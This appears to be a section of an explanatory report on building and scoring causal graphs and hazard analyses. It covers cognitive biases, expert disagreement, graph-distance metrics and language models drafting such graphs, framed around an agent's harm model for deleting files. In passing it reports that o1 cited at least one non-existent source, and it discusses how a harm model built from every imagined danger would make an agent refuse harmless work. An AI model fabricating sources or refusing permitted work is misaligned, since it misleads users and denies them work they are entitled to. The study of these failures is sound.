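Availability is the tendency to judge an event as likely because examples come easily to mind. In *Judged frequency of lethal events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge how often 41 causes of death occur. The participants thought that homicide killed about as many people as stroke, when stroke killed about 11 times as many. Two American newspapers had a similar slant, running about three times as many articles on homicides as on deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. The judgements correlated strongly with the two papers' coverage (0.89 and 0.85), even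 after the researchers allowed for true death rates. Slovic and colleagues do not conclude that the newspapers caused the misjudgements, since public concern also influences what newspapers print.

Telling people about this bias does not seem to be enough to prevent it. Lichtenstein and colleagues specifically instructed participants to avoid it, but the participants could not.

Group discussion can spread individual errors as well as correct them. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants said which of three lines matched another in length, after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. About 37% of the participants' answers agreed with the actors, while people judging alone made almost no mistakes. When one actor gave the right answer, participants conformed about a quarter as often. Comparing lines is very different from drawing causal graphs, and the pressure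 to conform could well be greater when a junior pharmacist has to contradict a consultant.

Asking people for private answers first is a sensible precaution against this. De Paepe and colleagues had people write notes on their own before discussing them, and held separate workshops for researchers and patients so that everyone would feel free to speak. They did not test whether these steps changed the graph.

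### Causes that nobody listed

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from a failure and branches into its possible causes, then into the causes of those. In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice missing branches, using a fault tree for a car that won't start. The full tree had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. One group of students saw the full tree, and two other groups saw trees with three of the main branches removed. Everyone estimated what share of starting failures belonged to each branch they saw.

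Students with the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "other". The first pruned tree left out the starting system, the ignition and mischief, so "other" should have risen to 46.8% to include those causes, but it rose only to 14.0%. In the second pruned tree it should have reached 61.1%, but reached only 22.7%. Students with the pruned trees gave most of the missing share to the remaining branches. For example, the battery's share rose from 26.4% in the full tree to 43.2% in the first pruned tree.

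The researchers then tried the full tree and the first pruned tree on car mechanics with about 15 years' experience. The mechanics' figure for "other" rose from 6.0% to 21.5%, when it should have risen to 44.1%. They moved about 41% of the share that should have gone to "other", while students with the same tree moved about 16%. This is a bigger difference than Slovic and colleagues suggest when they describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people, though its size is uncertain because there were only 29 mechanics. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found the same pattern in later experiments, where people who knew more about the domain were less biased but still failed to adjust fully.

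In a follow-up study, pruning causes from the tree lowered people's estimates of the total risk that a car would fail to start, which is a more worrying result for a harm model.

The original explanation was that people forget causes that aren't listed. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005) suggests a different one, that people may begin by giving each listed category an equal share and then adjust too little for what they know. That share is about 14% with seven categories and 25% with four. In five studies, probabilities shifted towards an equal split among whatever categories the researchers had chosen. Knowledge of the domain weakened the effect, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. The paper concludes that forgetting can't be the whole explanation.

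The two accounts suggest different remedies. If people forget causes, reminding them of the missing ones should help. If they tend to split probability equally among the boxes they see, dividing "backup failure" into three boxes could raise its total share even when everyone already had all three causes in mind. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated several 2003 experiments on this equal-split tendency with 603 Americans. Most of the findings were replicated, though the effects were weaker. Ding and Feldman did not repeat the fault-tree experiment.

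Participants in these studies examined diagrams drawn by someone else, rather than drawing their own, and had to notice what was missing. A person reviewing an agent's harm model has the same task. The reviewer can object to a doubtful arrow because it is on the page, but nothing there prompts them to consider a missing one.

Slovic and colleagues also collected examples of what experts overlook in real hazard assessments. Designers of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama had treated five emergency cooling systems as independent, but the systems' control cables ran close together, and one fire damaged all five. The DC-10 airliner's designers had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment could destroy vital controls, as happened on several early flights. People's reactions to a safety measure can also defeat it. Dams and levees encouraged building on flood plains,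 and average yearly flood losses rose.

The PocketOS deletion was similar to Browns Ferry in that the database and its backups shared one storage volume. The equivalent mistake in a causal graph is leaving out a common cause, and the graph still looks reasonable without it.

### Different people, different causes

Each person overlooks something, so a natural remedy is to ask more people. In the workshop on online consultation, the experts named seven confounders that the researchers had also included in a graph drawn from published studies, such as the patient's age and health. The researchers had six more, including the patient's gender and the clinician's experience. The experts named two that the researchers lacked: how well the patient speaks English and how well the patient copes with digital technology. Both seem obvious for a service that works through written messages online.

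De Paepe and colleagues built three graphs of whether poor executive functioning (difficulty holding attention and switching between tasks) keeps people in severe chronic pain. Eight researchers produced one graph over two half-days. For another, seven people with chronic pain suggested 60 factors in a two-hour meeting, and the facilitators grouped these factors and put them in time order. The third graph came from five published studies.

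The people with chronic pain contributed medication side effects and trauma later in life as confounders, and inconsistent care as a mediator. The literature added sex and more precise measures of social and economic position. The final graph had 18 confounders, while the published studies had adjusted for one to eight. Those studies mostly examined how chronic pain begins rather than why it persists, which may explain some of the difference.

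The researchers, however, decided which of the other groups' suggestions to keep. Two of the seven people with chronic pain listed the weather among the three things that most affected their pain, but it isn't in the final graph. Leaving it out may be right, because a confounder has to influence executive functioning as well as pain. But a different panel could have decided otherwise, and readers who saw only the graph wouldn't know there had been a choice.

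The researchers also disagreed among themselves about which way the causal graph's arrow between lifestyle and executive functioning should point. If poor executive functioning leads people to smoke more or exercise less, these habits are mediators, but if the habits affect executive functioning, they are confounders. The group narrowed "lifestyle" to a few specific behaviours, entered them as mediators, and planned to run the analysis both ways to see how much the choice mattered.

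### Two teams and one antibiotic ward round

Failure mode and effects analysis, a method from the aerospace and car industries, comes closer to a harm model. A team maps a process step by step and lists what could go wrong at each step, with causes and effects. The team scores each failure on severity, probability and how hard it would be to detect, usually from 1 to 10, and multiplies the three scores to get a priority number.

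In 2009 Shebl, Franklin and Barber had two teams of hospital staff independently analyse the process of prescribing, giving and monitoring the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The teams came from two hospitals under the same management. Westgard's *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (2012) summarises what each team produced.

| | Team 1 | Team 2 | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible failures | about 50 | about 50 | 17 |
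| Causes of failures | 21 | 32 | 10 |
| Recommendations | 26 | 39 | 9 |
| Total of the priority numbers | 1,165 | 4,518 | – |

The teams also disagreed about which five failures were most important. But they had described the main steps of the process in much the same way, and a researcher who watched the work on the wards for two weeks recorded those steps too. If this pattern is typical, the part of a harm model that leads to "task done" should be much easier to check against experts than the part that leads to "harm".

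Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by tagging one catch and counting the tagged fish in the next. The same method gives an estimate of about 147 possible failures (50 × 50 ÷ 17), of which the two teams together listed 83. This estimate is rough because both teams are likely to think of the obvious failures, which would make it too low, while differences in wording could hide real agreement and make it too high.

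There is more direct evidence that both teams missed possible failures. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared the lists with 22 incidents involving the two drugs, which staff had reported over three years. Nine were of types that neither team had listed, and in seven of those a patient had missed a dose. Missed doses are undramatic, so availability may explain why the teams didn't think of them, although the study did not test that. A consultant who read the lists also pointed out that they lacked checks for allergies.

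The teams rated most failures as considerably more severe than people who reported similar incidents did. Shebl and colleagues suggest that the reporters had seen what happened to the patient, while the teams had to imagine it and may have assumed the worst. An agent that writes a harm model before acting also has to imagine the outcome. But the incident reports are a weak standard too. In one comparison the study cites, a hospital reporting system caught only about 6% of the harmful events that a review of patient records found.

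Some of the fourfold gap between the teams' totals could come from the arithmetic. Because the method multiplies three scores, a team that scores about 57% higher on each scale gets nearly four times the total. The scores are also only rankings, so their product has no clear meaning. If severity is listed first, a failure with scores of 3, 8 and 8 and another with 8, 3 and 8 both total 192, but adding one point for severity raises the first to 256 and the second to 216.

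Two teams with 14 participants in all are too few to establish how much hazard analysts disagree in general. But the setting should have favoured agreement, because both teams worked for the same organisation and studied a routine process with two familiar drugs.

### Published graphs rarely give reasons

Experts who disagree about an arrow in a causal graph could compare their reasons if the graph included them. Tennant, Murray and colleagues (2020), in *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders*, reviewed 234 health studies from 1999 to 2017 that reported using causal graphs. Only 144 made a graph available. The median graph had 12 variables and 29 arrows. Twelve variables in time order allow 12 × 11 ÷ 2 = 66 arrows, so anyone who draws a graph of that size is claiming that one variable affects another in 29 cases and doesn't in the other 37.

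The graphs varied widely in density, from 12% of possible arrows in the sparsest to 100% in four of them. The disk-cleaning graph has five of its 15 possible arrows, or 33%. Some of this variation must reflect the subject matter, but some probably reflects whether the authors added or removed arrows and how they treated uncertain ones.

Only eight of the 144 studies (6%) cited a source for any arrow. None reported checking whether its graph was compatible with its data. Such a check can expose some incorrect graphs, although a graph that passes may still be wrong.

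Deng and Du (2026), in *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals*, examined 72 graphs from four of the most prestigious journals in medicine. Eleven (15%) came with published evidence for their arrows, another 11 came with a claim that evidence existed but no citation, and the remaining 50 had no stated basis. Researchers reported involving experts in 11 of the graphs. Others may have consulted experts without mentioning it, so the underlying work may have been better than these figures suggest.

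Many authors did not follow their own graphs. In 54% of cases, they adjusted for a different set of variables than the graph called for. When they left out a confounder, it was usually because data were missing. About a third also adjusted for extra variables. Most of these were in the graph but were not confounders, and the rest were not in the graph. Like Hahm and colleagues' agents, medical researchers are evidently free to depart from their diagrams.

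### What counts as the correct graph

A causal question can have a correct answer even when experts disagree about it. If a panel disagrees about whether deleting the logs would destroy the only audit record, an administrator could find out by trying it on a copy of the system. Some disagreements are only apparent, because two people have included different variables in their models, as with the switch and the lamp.

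Treating one group's graph as the truth is a problem because other experts may disagree with it. If one antibiotic team's list had been the reference and the other's the draft, only 17 of the draft's 50 or so failures (34%) would have counted as right. In the online consultation study, the experts listed nine confounders and the researchers 13, with seven appearing on both lists. A language model with similar scores might know less than these professionals, or it might differ from them only as they differ from each other. Its score therefore means little without a second group of experts to compare it with. De Paepe and colleagues see the main value of a causal graph as making assumptions open to argument, more than representing reality correctly.

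What a reference graph should include also depends on its purpose. Rodrigues and colleagues wanted to know which variables to adjust for, so they advised that a graph often doesn't need mediators, and they dropped the one mediator, patient empowerment, that their data were unlikely to capture. A harm model needs mediators because they show how an action leads to harm. A graph with a single arrow from "clean-up action" to "harm" would be acceptable for estimating the total effect of deletion, but almost useless to an agent trying to work out that compression is safe.

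Merging several experts' graphs solves only part of the problem. Keeping every confounder that any expert suggested makes sense, because leaving out a real one biases the result. In a harm model, the same rule would collect every danger anyone had imagined, and an agent that took them all seriously would refuse a lot of harmless work. Keeping only what everyone agrees on would have kept just 17 of the antibiotic teams' 83 failures.

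A better reference would record which arrows the experts agree on, which they dispute and what evidence supports each one. Graders could then mark a draft wrong for lacking an undisputed arrow, but not for taking a side in a live dispute. Rodrigues and colleagues allow for something similar, saying that a lack of consensus can lead to a set of graphs instead of one. Even then, the experts may all have missed the same thing. Missed doses accounted for seven of the 22 incidents that staff reported, but neither antibiotic team listed them, so a language model that warned about them would have been marked down for a spurious failure even against the two lists combined.

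## Scoring a drafted graph against a reference

Once somebody has chosen a reference graph, scoring a draft is mostly a matter of counting. Researchers disagree about what to count, and the choice can decide which draft looks best. Four drafts of the disk-space graph illustrate this. Each has the right six variables and is one arrow away from the true graph:

- **Draft A** lacks the arrow from the clean-up action to the loss of the audit record.
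- **Draft B** has a spurious arrow from free space to harm.
- **Draft C** reverses the arrow from the clean-up action to the loss of the record.
- **Draft D** lacks the arrow from "backup exists" to the loss of the record.

### Counting arrows

Precision is the share of drafted arrows that are in the reference graph, and recall is the share of reference arrows that are in the draft. Draft A has four arrows, all correct, so its precision is 4 ÷ 4 = 1.0. The reference has five, so its recall is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. The F1 score combines the two:

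F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Draft A's F1 is 2 × 1.0 × 0.8 ÷ 1.8 = 0.89. When precision and recall are far apart, F1 is close to the lower one, so a draft with every possible arrow scores poorly despite its perfect recall.

Structural Hamming distance (SHD) is the number of edits needed to turn the draft into the reference:

SHD = missing edges + spurious edges + reversed edges

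| Draft | Precision | Recall | F1 | SHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no arrow from action to record lost | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1 |
| B: extra arrow from free space to harm | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1 |
| C: arrow from action to record lost reversed | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 |
| D: no arrow from backup to record lost | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1 |

These scores don't measure how dangerous a draft's errors are. Drafts A and D score the same on all four measures, although draft A lacks the only route from deletion to harm and draft D includes it. The measures weight every edge equally, whatever depends on it. *GRID* (2025), which concerns causal graphs of buildings, adds measures of cost and risk, but only for spurious edges. Draft A has none, so it would look free of risk.

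Draft C has the lowest F1 because a reversal counts as one spurious arrow and one missing arrow. Papers score reversals differently, so their results are not always comparable. Tench and Demeester (2026), in *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model-Averaging for Causal Discovery*, count a reversed arrow as half right, which would raise draft C's recall to 0.9. *CausalGrade* (2026) uses a version of SHD that counts a reversal twice, which would put draft C two edits from the truth.

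SHD also tends to grow with the size of the graph, so *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues, 2026) divides it by the number of ordered pairs of variables, n(n − 1). With six variables there are 30 such pairs, so each of the four drafts scores 1 ÷ 30, or about 0.03. But a graph with no arrows scores only 5 ÷ 30, or about 0.17. Most pairs in a typical causal graph have no arrow between them, so a low normalised distance may be weak evidence that a draft is accurate.

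### Counting wrong predictions

Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, proposed counting wrong predictions instead of wrong arrows. Take two variables, X and Y, and ask what setting X would do to Y. An analyst who has a draft graph and plenty of data can work this out by adjusting for the parents of X, which are the variables with arrows into X:

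P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) × P(z), added up over every combination of values z of X's parents

The kidney-stone comparison used the same calculation, with stone size as the parent. If the draft shows Y as a parent of X, the analyst concludes that setting X does not change Y. The structural intervention distance (SID) is the number of ordered pairs (X, Y) for which this procedure can give a wrong answer when the reference graph is true.

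Draft C has an SID of 6 out of a possible 30, draft A has 3, draft D has 1 and draft B has 0. In draft C, the loss of the record is a parent of the clean-up action. An analyst estimating the action's effect on harm would therefore hold the loss fixed, repeating the mediator mistake.

Draft B scores 0 because its extra arrow only leads the analyst to adjust for something unnecessary. Peters and Bühlmann prove that SID is zero whenever the draft contains all the reference arrows, however many others it has. A saturated graph of the disk problem has 15 arrows, and it would also score 0 if it contained the five true ones, even though the other ten would be spurious. With enough data, a statistician can tolerate the extra arrows, but an agent reading the graph would find nearly everything connected to harm. Peters and Bühlmann suggest also reporting the difference in the number of arrows, which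 would show that the draft has too many.

Draft A's score is misleading in another way. Its three wrong predictions are about how losing the record affects the clean-up action, free space and the finished job, none of which the agent needs to know. SID counts the action's effect on harm as correct, even though the draft shows no path between them, because it assumes an analyst will estimate the effect's size from data, and the data would show harm following deletions. An agent that only reads the diagram has no such data to correct the draft's error.

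*Adjustment Identification Distance* (Henckel, Würtzen and Weichwald, 2024) develops a family of measures that includes SID. One of them, the ancestor adjustment distance, is closer to how an agent would read a harm model. It assumes that if the graph has no directed path from X to Y, the user concludes that X has no effect on Y. If there is a path, the user adjusts for all of X's direct and indirect causes. Graders can also restrict the count to the pairs they care about. If they count only the clean-up action's effect on harm, drafts A and C score 1, and drafts B and D score 0.

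This score is the most useful of these for finding a hidden danger, because it identifies the two drafts with no path from deletion to harm. But draft B still gets a perfect score despite containing a false alarm, so a grader worried about needless refusals would have to report precision as well.

*Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (2026) says researchers commonly observe that the choice of metric affects which method looks best. Peters and Bühlmann give an example with five variables in which one extra arrow produces an SID of 0 and one reversed arrow produces an SID of 8, the most a single edit can cause in a graph of that size. In their simulations with 40 variables and 100 observations, the PC algorithm, a standard method for learning graphs from data, scored best by SHD and worst by SID.

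SHD and SID also disagree on graphs drafted by language models. In *Causal Modeling of Adverse Pregnancy Outcomes via Adaptive LLM Proposals*, Komarasamy, Mathur and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 draft the ALARM network, a patient-monitoring model with 37 variables. They compared single drafts with an iterative method that generates many drafts, scores them against data and shows the best ones to the model before it tries again. The iterative method had a worse SHD than the single drafts (66.0 against 48.2) but a better SID (139.8 against 205.7).

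Komarasamy and colleagues treat SID as their main measure. They argue that in medicine, wrongly assuming that two things are unrelated is worse than wrongly assuming they are linked. The same is often true of a harm model, but a grader who relies on SID accepts any number of overcautious errors.

### The trouble with asking about one pair at a time

A grader who counts arrows can give a low score to an expert with perfect knowledge of the subject. Vashishtha, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Order*, attribute this to the common practice of asking an expert about two variables at a time. Whether a cause counts as direct depends on which other variables are in the graph, as with the switch and the lamp, and a question about only two variables leaves the others out.

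A perfect expert who answered such questions about every pair would draw an arrow from each variable to everything it affects, directly or indirectly. In the disk-space graph, that adds three spurious arrows: from the clean-up action to "task done", from the clean-up action to harm, and from "backup exists" to harm. The expert's graph has an SHD of 3 and an F1 of 0.77, which is worse than any of the four flawed drafts.

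Something like this may have happened in the pregnancy study. Komarasamy and colleagues compared drafts with an obstetrics expert's graph of 31 arrows, as well as with ALARM. The repeated method recovered all 31 of the expert's arrows and added 30 more, for a precision of about 51%. The expert then reviewed the extra arrows and rated 26 as established and four as plausible. Counting the 26 as correct would raise precision to 93%. The expert's graph may have been incomplete, or the expert may have been agreeing that one thing leads to another without judging whether the link was direct. The expert thought one of the plausible arrows, from a family history of diabetes to preterm birth, was probably indirect.

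An agent using Causal Influence Prompting drafts its whole diagram at once, so it can account for mediators. Mistaking an indirect effect for a direct one is more likely when a reviewer checks the arrows one by one. A knowledgeable reviewer who is asked whether the clean-up action can cause harm would say yes, and might then approve a spurious direct arrow.

### Scoring the order of causes

Vashishtha and colleagues propose asking experts for a causal order instead of a graph. A causal order lists the variables so that every cause comes before its effects. They score it by topological divergence, the number of reference arrows that point from a later variable in the list to an earlier one. The perfect expert always scores 0, because an indirect cause still comes before its effect. In a simulation with six variables, graphs with a divergence of 0 had SHDs from 0 to 14.

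They also tested whether SHD or the divergence better tracks errors in estimated effects. On a small network about cancer, they kept the divergence at 0 while SHD rose from 0 to 4, and the error in the estimated effect stayed at 0. When they kept SHD at 2 and raised the divergence from 0 to 2, the error rose from 0 to 0.50. On a network about lung disease, the error stayed at 0 while SHD rose to 10, but at an SHD of 3, the error rose from 0.14 to 0.57 as the divergence rose from 1 to 3.

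This result is less surprising given how Vashishtha and colleagues estimate an effect. They adjust for every variable that comes earlier in the order, so changing an arrow without changing the order should make little difference to the estimate. The method also needs data and assumes that no common cause is missing from the list of variables.

For a harm model, the more serious weakness is that an order doesn't show whether an arrow is missing. Draft A is compatible both with an order that puts the clean-up action before the loss of the record, which has a divergence of 0, and with one that puts the loss first, which has a divergence of 1. Draft C always scores 1 because its reversed arrow requires the loss to come first.

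### Asking about three variables

When language models are asked about pairs of variables, their answers often form cycles, which leave no valid order. Vashishtha and colleagues therefore ask about three variables at a time and require an answer without a cycle. Six variables make 20 triplets, and each pair appears in four of them. The answers for each pair count as votes for an arrow one way, an arrow the other way or no arrow. A stronger expert breaks ties, and a final step removes uncertain arrows if cycles remain.

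The researchers tried this with 15 people who had undergraduate-level training in science or engineering but none in causality. Three people worked on each network, and nobody saw the same network in both formats. The table gives SHD first and topological divergence second. A dash means that cycles left no order to score.

| Network | People, pairs | People, triplets | GPT-3.5, pairs | GPT-3.5, triplets |
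|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake (5 variables) | 4.67 / 0 | 1.67 / 0 | 7 / 0 | 4 / 0 |
| Cancer (5) | 4.33 / 0 | 3.67 / 0 | 6 / 0 | 6 / 1 |
| Survey (6) | 6.33 / – | 3.67 / 0 | 12 / 3 | 9 / 0 |
| Asia-M (7) | 11.67 / – | 11.33 / 1.33 | 15 / – | 11 / 1 |

People did better with triplets on every network, and none of their triplet graphs contained a cycle. But some of the improvement came from the expert that broke their ties, which was an oracle with access to the true graph. The Asia-M results also show that SHD can be a poor measure of what people know. That network has only eight arrows, so an empty graph would have an SHD of eight, lower than the human annotators' in both formats. Yet with triplets, the annotators put only 1.33 of its arrows in the wrong order on average.

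Vashishtha and colleagues offer a proof that triplets reduce mistakes. It assumes that an expert who has judged two of the three pairs won't complete a cycle with the third. This can exclude a wrong answer if the first two answers are right, but it can exclude the right answer if one of them is wrong. The final sum in the proof appears to omit some cases. With all 25 possible graphs counted equally, an expert who is rarely wrong would make about 8% more mistakes on the third pair. The proof doesn't cover voting, which is a likelier source of any benefit.

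On Child, a medical network with 20 variables, GPT-3.5's SHD was 177 with pairs and 138 with triplets, and the triplet graph still had at least 391 cycles. Removing the cycles cut the SHD to 28 and the divergence to 1, but it left ten of the 20 variables without any arrows, so most of the improvement came from deleting arrows. An agent that removed cycles from its harm model this way could delete the link between the clean-up action and the lost record just because it was unsure of that link.

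A graph without cycles can also be badly wrong. Phi-3, a much smaller model than GPT-4, produced no cycles on Child with triplets, while GPT-4 produced more than 10,000 with pairs. But Phi-3's order reversed 17 of the true arrows. These models are now old and newer ones may do better, but the argument about pairs applies even to a perfect expert.

### When a variable is missing

All these measures work best when the two graphs have the same variables. Kumar, Komarasamy and Vashishtha and their colleagues supplied the variables in their tests, but an agent writing a harm model has to think of them itself. Suppose it draws only two arrows, from the clean-up action to free space and from free space to "task done". If the grader compares the graphs on those three variables alone, the draft scores perfectly, with an F1 of 1.0 and an SHD and SID of 0. Against the full reference graph, its recall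 is 0.4, because it includes two of the five arrows.

*Graph Distance Based on Cause-Effect Estimands with Latents* (2025) extends effect-based distances to graphs with unobserved variables. Even this distance would not detect the omission if the grader first reduced the reference graph to the agent's three variables. The lost record is not a common cause of any two of them, so leaving it out doesn't change how they affect one another.

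## What language models leave out when set beside experts

A draft can lack an arrow because the language model listed both variables but didn't connect them, or because it left one of them out. Draft A of the disk-space graph lacks one arrow, from the clean-up action to the lost audit record. A draft that left out the lost record as a variable would lack three of the five arrows. A reviewer can look for missing arrows by checking each pair of variables in the draft, but has no similar list to check for missing variables.

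Researchers have compared language models with experts in medicine and engineering. The medical studies mostly concern confounders, which matter less to an agent than how its actions could lead to harm. The engineering studies are about harm itself, but few count what the models missed. Nearly all the models tested are older than today's best.

### Fifteen graphs for a statin study

Aziz and Brookhart (2025), in *Can Contemporary Large Language Models Provide the Domain Knowledge Needed*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 for a causal graph to guide a hypothetical study of whether statins, which lower cholesterol, prevent cardiovascular disease. The models had to supply the variables themselves, as an agent does when it writes a harm model. GPT-4o received four different prompts, and o1, which reasons at length before it answers, received only the plainest one. They ran each of these five combinations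 of model and prompt three times, which produced 15 graphs.

The two researchers checked every graph for seven items from a standard cardiovascular risk score: age, gender, race, cholesterol, high blood pressure, diabetes and smoking. The table lists each item that was ever missing and how many of the three runs lacked it.

| Model and prompt | Race | Cholesterol | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain request | 3 | 0 | 1 |
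| GPT-4o, one worked example | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, list of instructions | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o, step-by-step reasoning | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o1, plain request | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The clearest error is that o1 omitted cholesterol every time. Cholesterol is an obvious confounder, because doctors prescribe statins largely to patients whose cholesterol is high, and high cholesterol also raises the risk of heart disease. The model gave a reason and a source for the variables it did list, although at least one of the sources did not exist. A well-argued list is therefore weak evidence that no important variable is missing.

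Race is a less clear case. The checklist comes from a formula for predicting disease, and a good predictor isn't necessarily a confounder. Race would be a confounder if it influenced both who receives statins and who falls ill. Aziz and Brookhart expect leaving it out to bias a study's results, because health disparities in cardiovascular disease are well documented. They had no reference graph, so they counted missing variables but not missing edges. They noticed that one run traced a path from socioeconomic status through diet and cholesterol to cardiovascular risk, but that the models did not consistently produce longer paths like this one.

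### Knowing a cause without mentioning it

A language model that never mentions a cause may still recognise it when asked. Huntington-Klein and Murray (2024), in *Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?*, tested this by naming one variable at a time and asking whether it was a confounder. The design is unusually good, but the results are now mainly of historical interest because they come from older models (GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet).

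The questions came from the Coronary Drug Project, a trial of treatments for men who had already had a heart attack. In the placebo group, the death rates of men who took their pills as instructed and men who did not differed by 13.1 percentage points. A placebo should hardly affect survival, so nearly all of that gap must come from confounders, such as how ill the men were. In 1980 the trial's analysts adjusted for the confounders they knew of and reduced the gap to 9.4 points. Later analyses, with a revised list of confounders and better statistical methods, reduced it to 2.5. The experts' choices therefore have some support from data, which is rare for a reference of this kind.

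Asked directly, all three models accepted most of the confounders on the 1980 list, which includes race. They accepted a much smaller share of those experts added in 2016, and only GPT-4o accepted even half. All ten additions were variables from the 1980 list measured again during the trial, such as whether a patient was taking diuretics. The models seem to have recognised these variables as confounders but not their later values. An agent could make a similar mistake by finding a backup at the start of a job and assuming it still exists an hour later.

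A model can accept most of the confounders that experts chose without reliably distinguishing them from other variables. When Huntington-Klein and Murray asked separately about a variable's effect on pill-taking and on death, Claude accepted 80% to 86% of the variables that experts had chosen, but also 65% to 74% of those they had rejected. The researchers concede that they can't prove the experts right where the models' answers differ, but they doubt that the models were right, because their answers changed so much from one attempt to the next.

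Sheth, Abdelnabi and Fritz (2024), in *Hypothesizing Missing Causal Variables with LLMs*, gave seven models of the time a task between free recall and recognition. They removed a variable from a known causal graph, showed the models the rest, and asked for five suggestions of what was missing. The models were better at restoring mediators and variables with several causes than variables with no causes or no effects in the graph. They also did better when more arrows touched the missing variable.

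In the disk-space graph, the lost audit record is a mediator with three arrows, so it should be fairly easy for a model to restore. "Backup exists" would be harder because it has no causes and only one arrow. An agent writing a harm model has a more difficult task than either, because nobody tells it that a variable is missing or shows it the surrounding arrows.

### Missing edges between listed variables

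When researchers supply the variables, a language model can leave out only the edges, the causal links between them. Mathur, Singh and colleagues (2025) supplied the variables for two medical graphs in *LLMs for Causal Reasoning in Medicine?*. One graph had 13 variables about complications in a first pregnancy, and the other had eight about brain injury in children on a machine that does the work of the heart and lungs. Six models drew each graph both all at once from the full list of variables and by answering a yes-or-no question about each pair.

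Mathur and colleagues report the structural Hamming distance and the number of spurious edges, which includes reversed edges. Subtracting the number of spurious edges from the distance gives the number of edges the experts drew that a draft lacked in either direction.

| Model | Life support, drawn at once | Pregnancy, drawn at once | Pregnancy, pair by pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | 8 | 17 |
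| DeepSeek | 0 | 11 | 13 |
| Gemini | 0 | 7 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 15 | 10 |
| LLaMA | 1 | 15 | 4 |
| OpenBioLLM | 4 | 10 | 5 |

The models joined nearly every pair of variables that the experts had joined in the small life-support graph, but not in the large pregnancy graph. GPT-4o's pregnancy graph had 20 of the experts' 35 arrows. A shortage of published research doesn't explain this, since a Google Scholar search found about 80 times as many results on pregnancy complications as on the life-support question. But the experts' pregnancy graph has more than four times as many arrows as their life-support graph, which gave the models many more chances to omit one.

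Asking LLaMA about every pair of variables cut its missing edges from 15 to four, but its graph then also contained 41 spurious edges. Claude left out more edges when it answered pair by pair, perhaps because the prompt told models to answer "No" when the answer was unknown. A causal model of harms built under that rule would leave out any danger that the language model was unsure about.

A missing edge can also lead to a spurious one. After Mathur and colleagues refined Gemini's pregnancy graph, it lacked the experts' arrow from polycystic ovary syndrome, a hormonal disorder, to body mass index. It also had two arrows the experts had not drawn, from the syndrome directly to high blood pressure and to preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. These direct arrows may stand in for the missing path through body weight. A harm model would have the same fault if it had an arrow directly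 from the clean-up action to harm but no path through the lost record.

Gemini's list of variables included race this time, and its refined graph showed race as a cause of preeclampsia, as the experts' graph did. It also showed race as a cause of high blood pressure, which the experts' graph did not. Together with the 1980 confounders that models accepted, this suggests that race was missing from all 15 statin graphs because the models didn't bring it up, not because they lacked information about its possible effects. The studies used different models and diseases, so the comparison is loose. If it holds, giving the model a checklist of commonly omitted variables might help more than asking it to reason more.

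The refinement made omissions worse. Mathur and colleagues removed arrows that were impossible given the order of events, then deleted others until the graph best fitted the patients' data. In the life-support graphs, missing arrows rose from none to about two for Claude and from two to about five for GPT-4o. Some of the deleted arrows were probably reversed, but the procedure can't add arrows, and it had data on only 71 patients. An agent that prunes its harm model to fit a short log of past runs could lose the arrows for harms that haven't happened yet.

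In *Causal Models with Tiny Data*, Singh, Mathur and colleagues studied how far people with dementia in rural and Indigenous communities travel from home, and what affects the burden on their caregivers. They used three newer models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2. Each model drew a causal graph linking the same nine variables, as did a group of experts. Six arrows appeared in all three models' graphs. The experts drew five of them in the same direction and one in the opposite direction.

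Singh and colleagues report that the models excluded social and economic factors such as sex and education, which the experts considered important causes. This is slightly too strong, because one of the six shared arrows runs from the caregiver's education to the caregiver's burden. The missing arrows were between variables the models had been given, so a checklist alone would not have prevented the omissions.

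Singh and colleagues also tested the graphs against data, since leaving out a connection implies that certain variables are statistically independent. The experts' graph implied 113 such independences, and the models' graphs between 23 and 45. Among the relationships where the data indicated dependence, the experts' graph wrongly implied independence in 53% of cases, compared with 33% to 48% for the models, so by this measure the experts had left out more. But the data came from only 20 patients, far too few to settle the matter. A standard algorithm that learned from the data alone found no causal arrows, and a hybrid method that pruned the experts' and models' graphs to fit the data deleted nearly all of their connections.

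### Language models as hazard analysts

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is closer to an agent's harm model than any of these medical graphs. Analysts list the losses to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them, and the "unsafe control actions", which are commands that cause a hazard in certain circumstances, such as deleting the logs when there is no backup.

Results for models that work alone are mostly poor. *A Case Study of STPA using ChatGPT* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) analysed an automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand, and concluded that ChatGPT might be inadequate without human intervention but might outperform human experts with careful design. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) found that ChatGPT and Gemini did not analyse the system as a whole or follow up on their own earlier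 outputs. In a causal graph, the second failing would show up as missing edges between a hazard found in one step and the losses or commands found in another.

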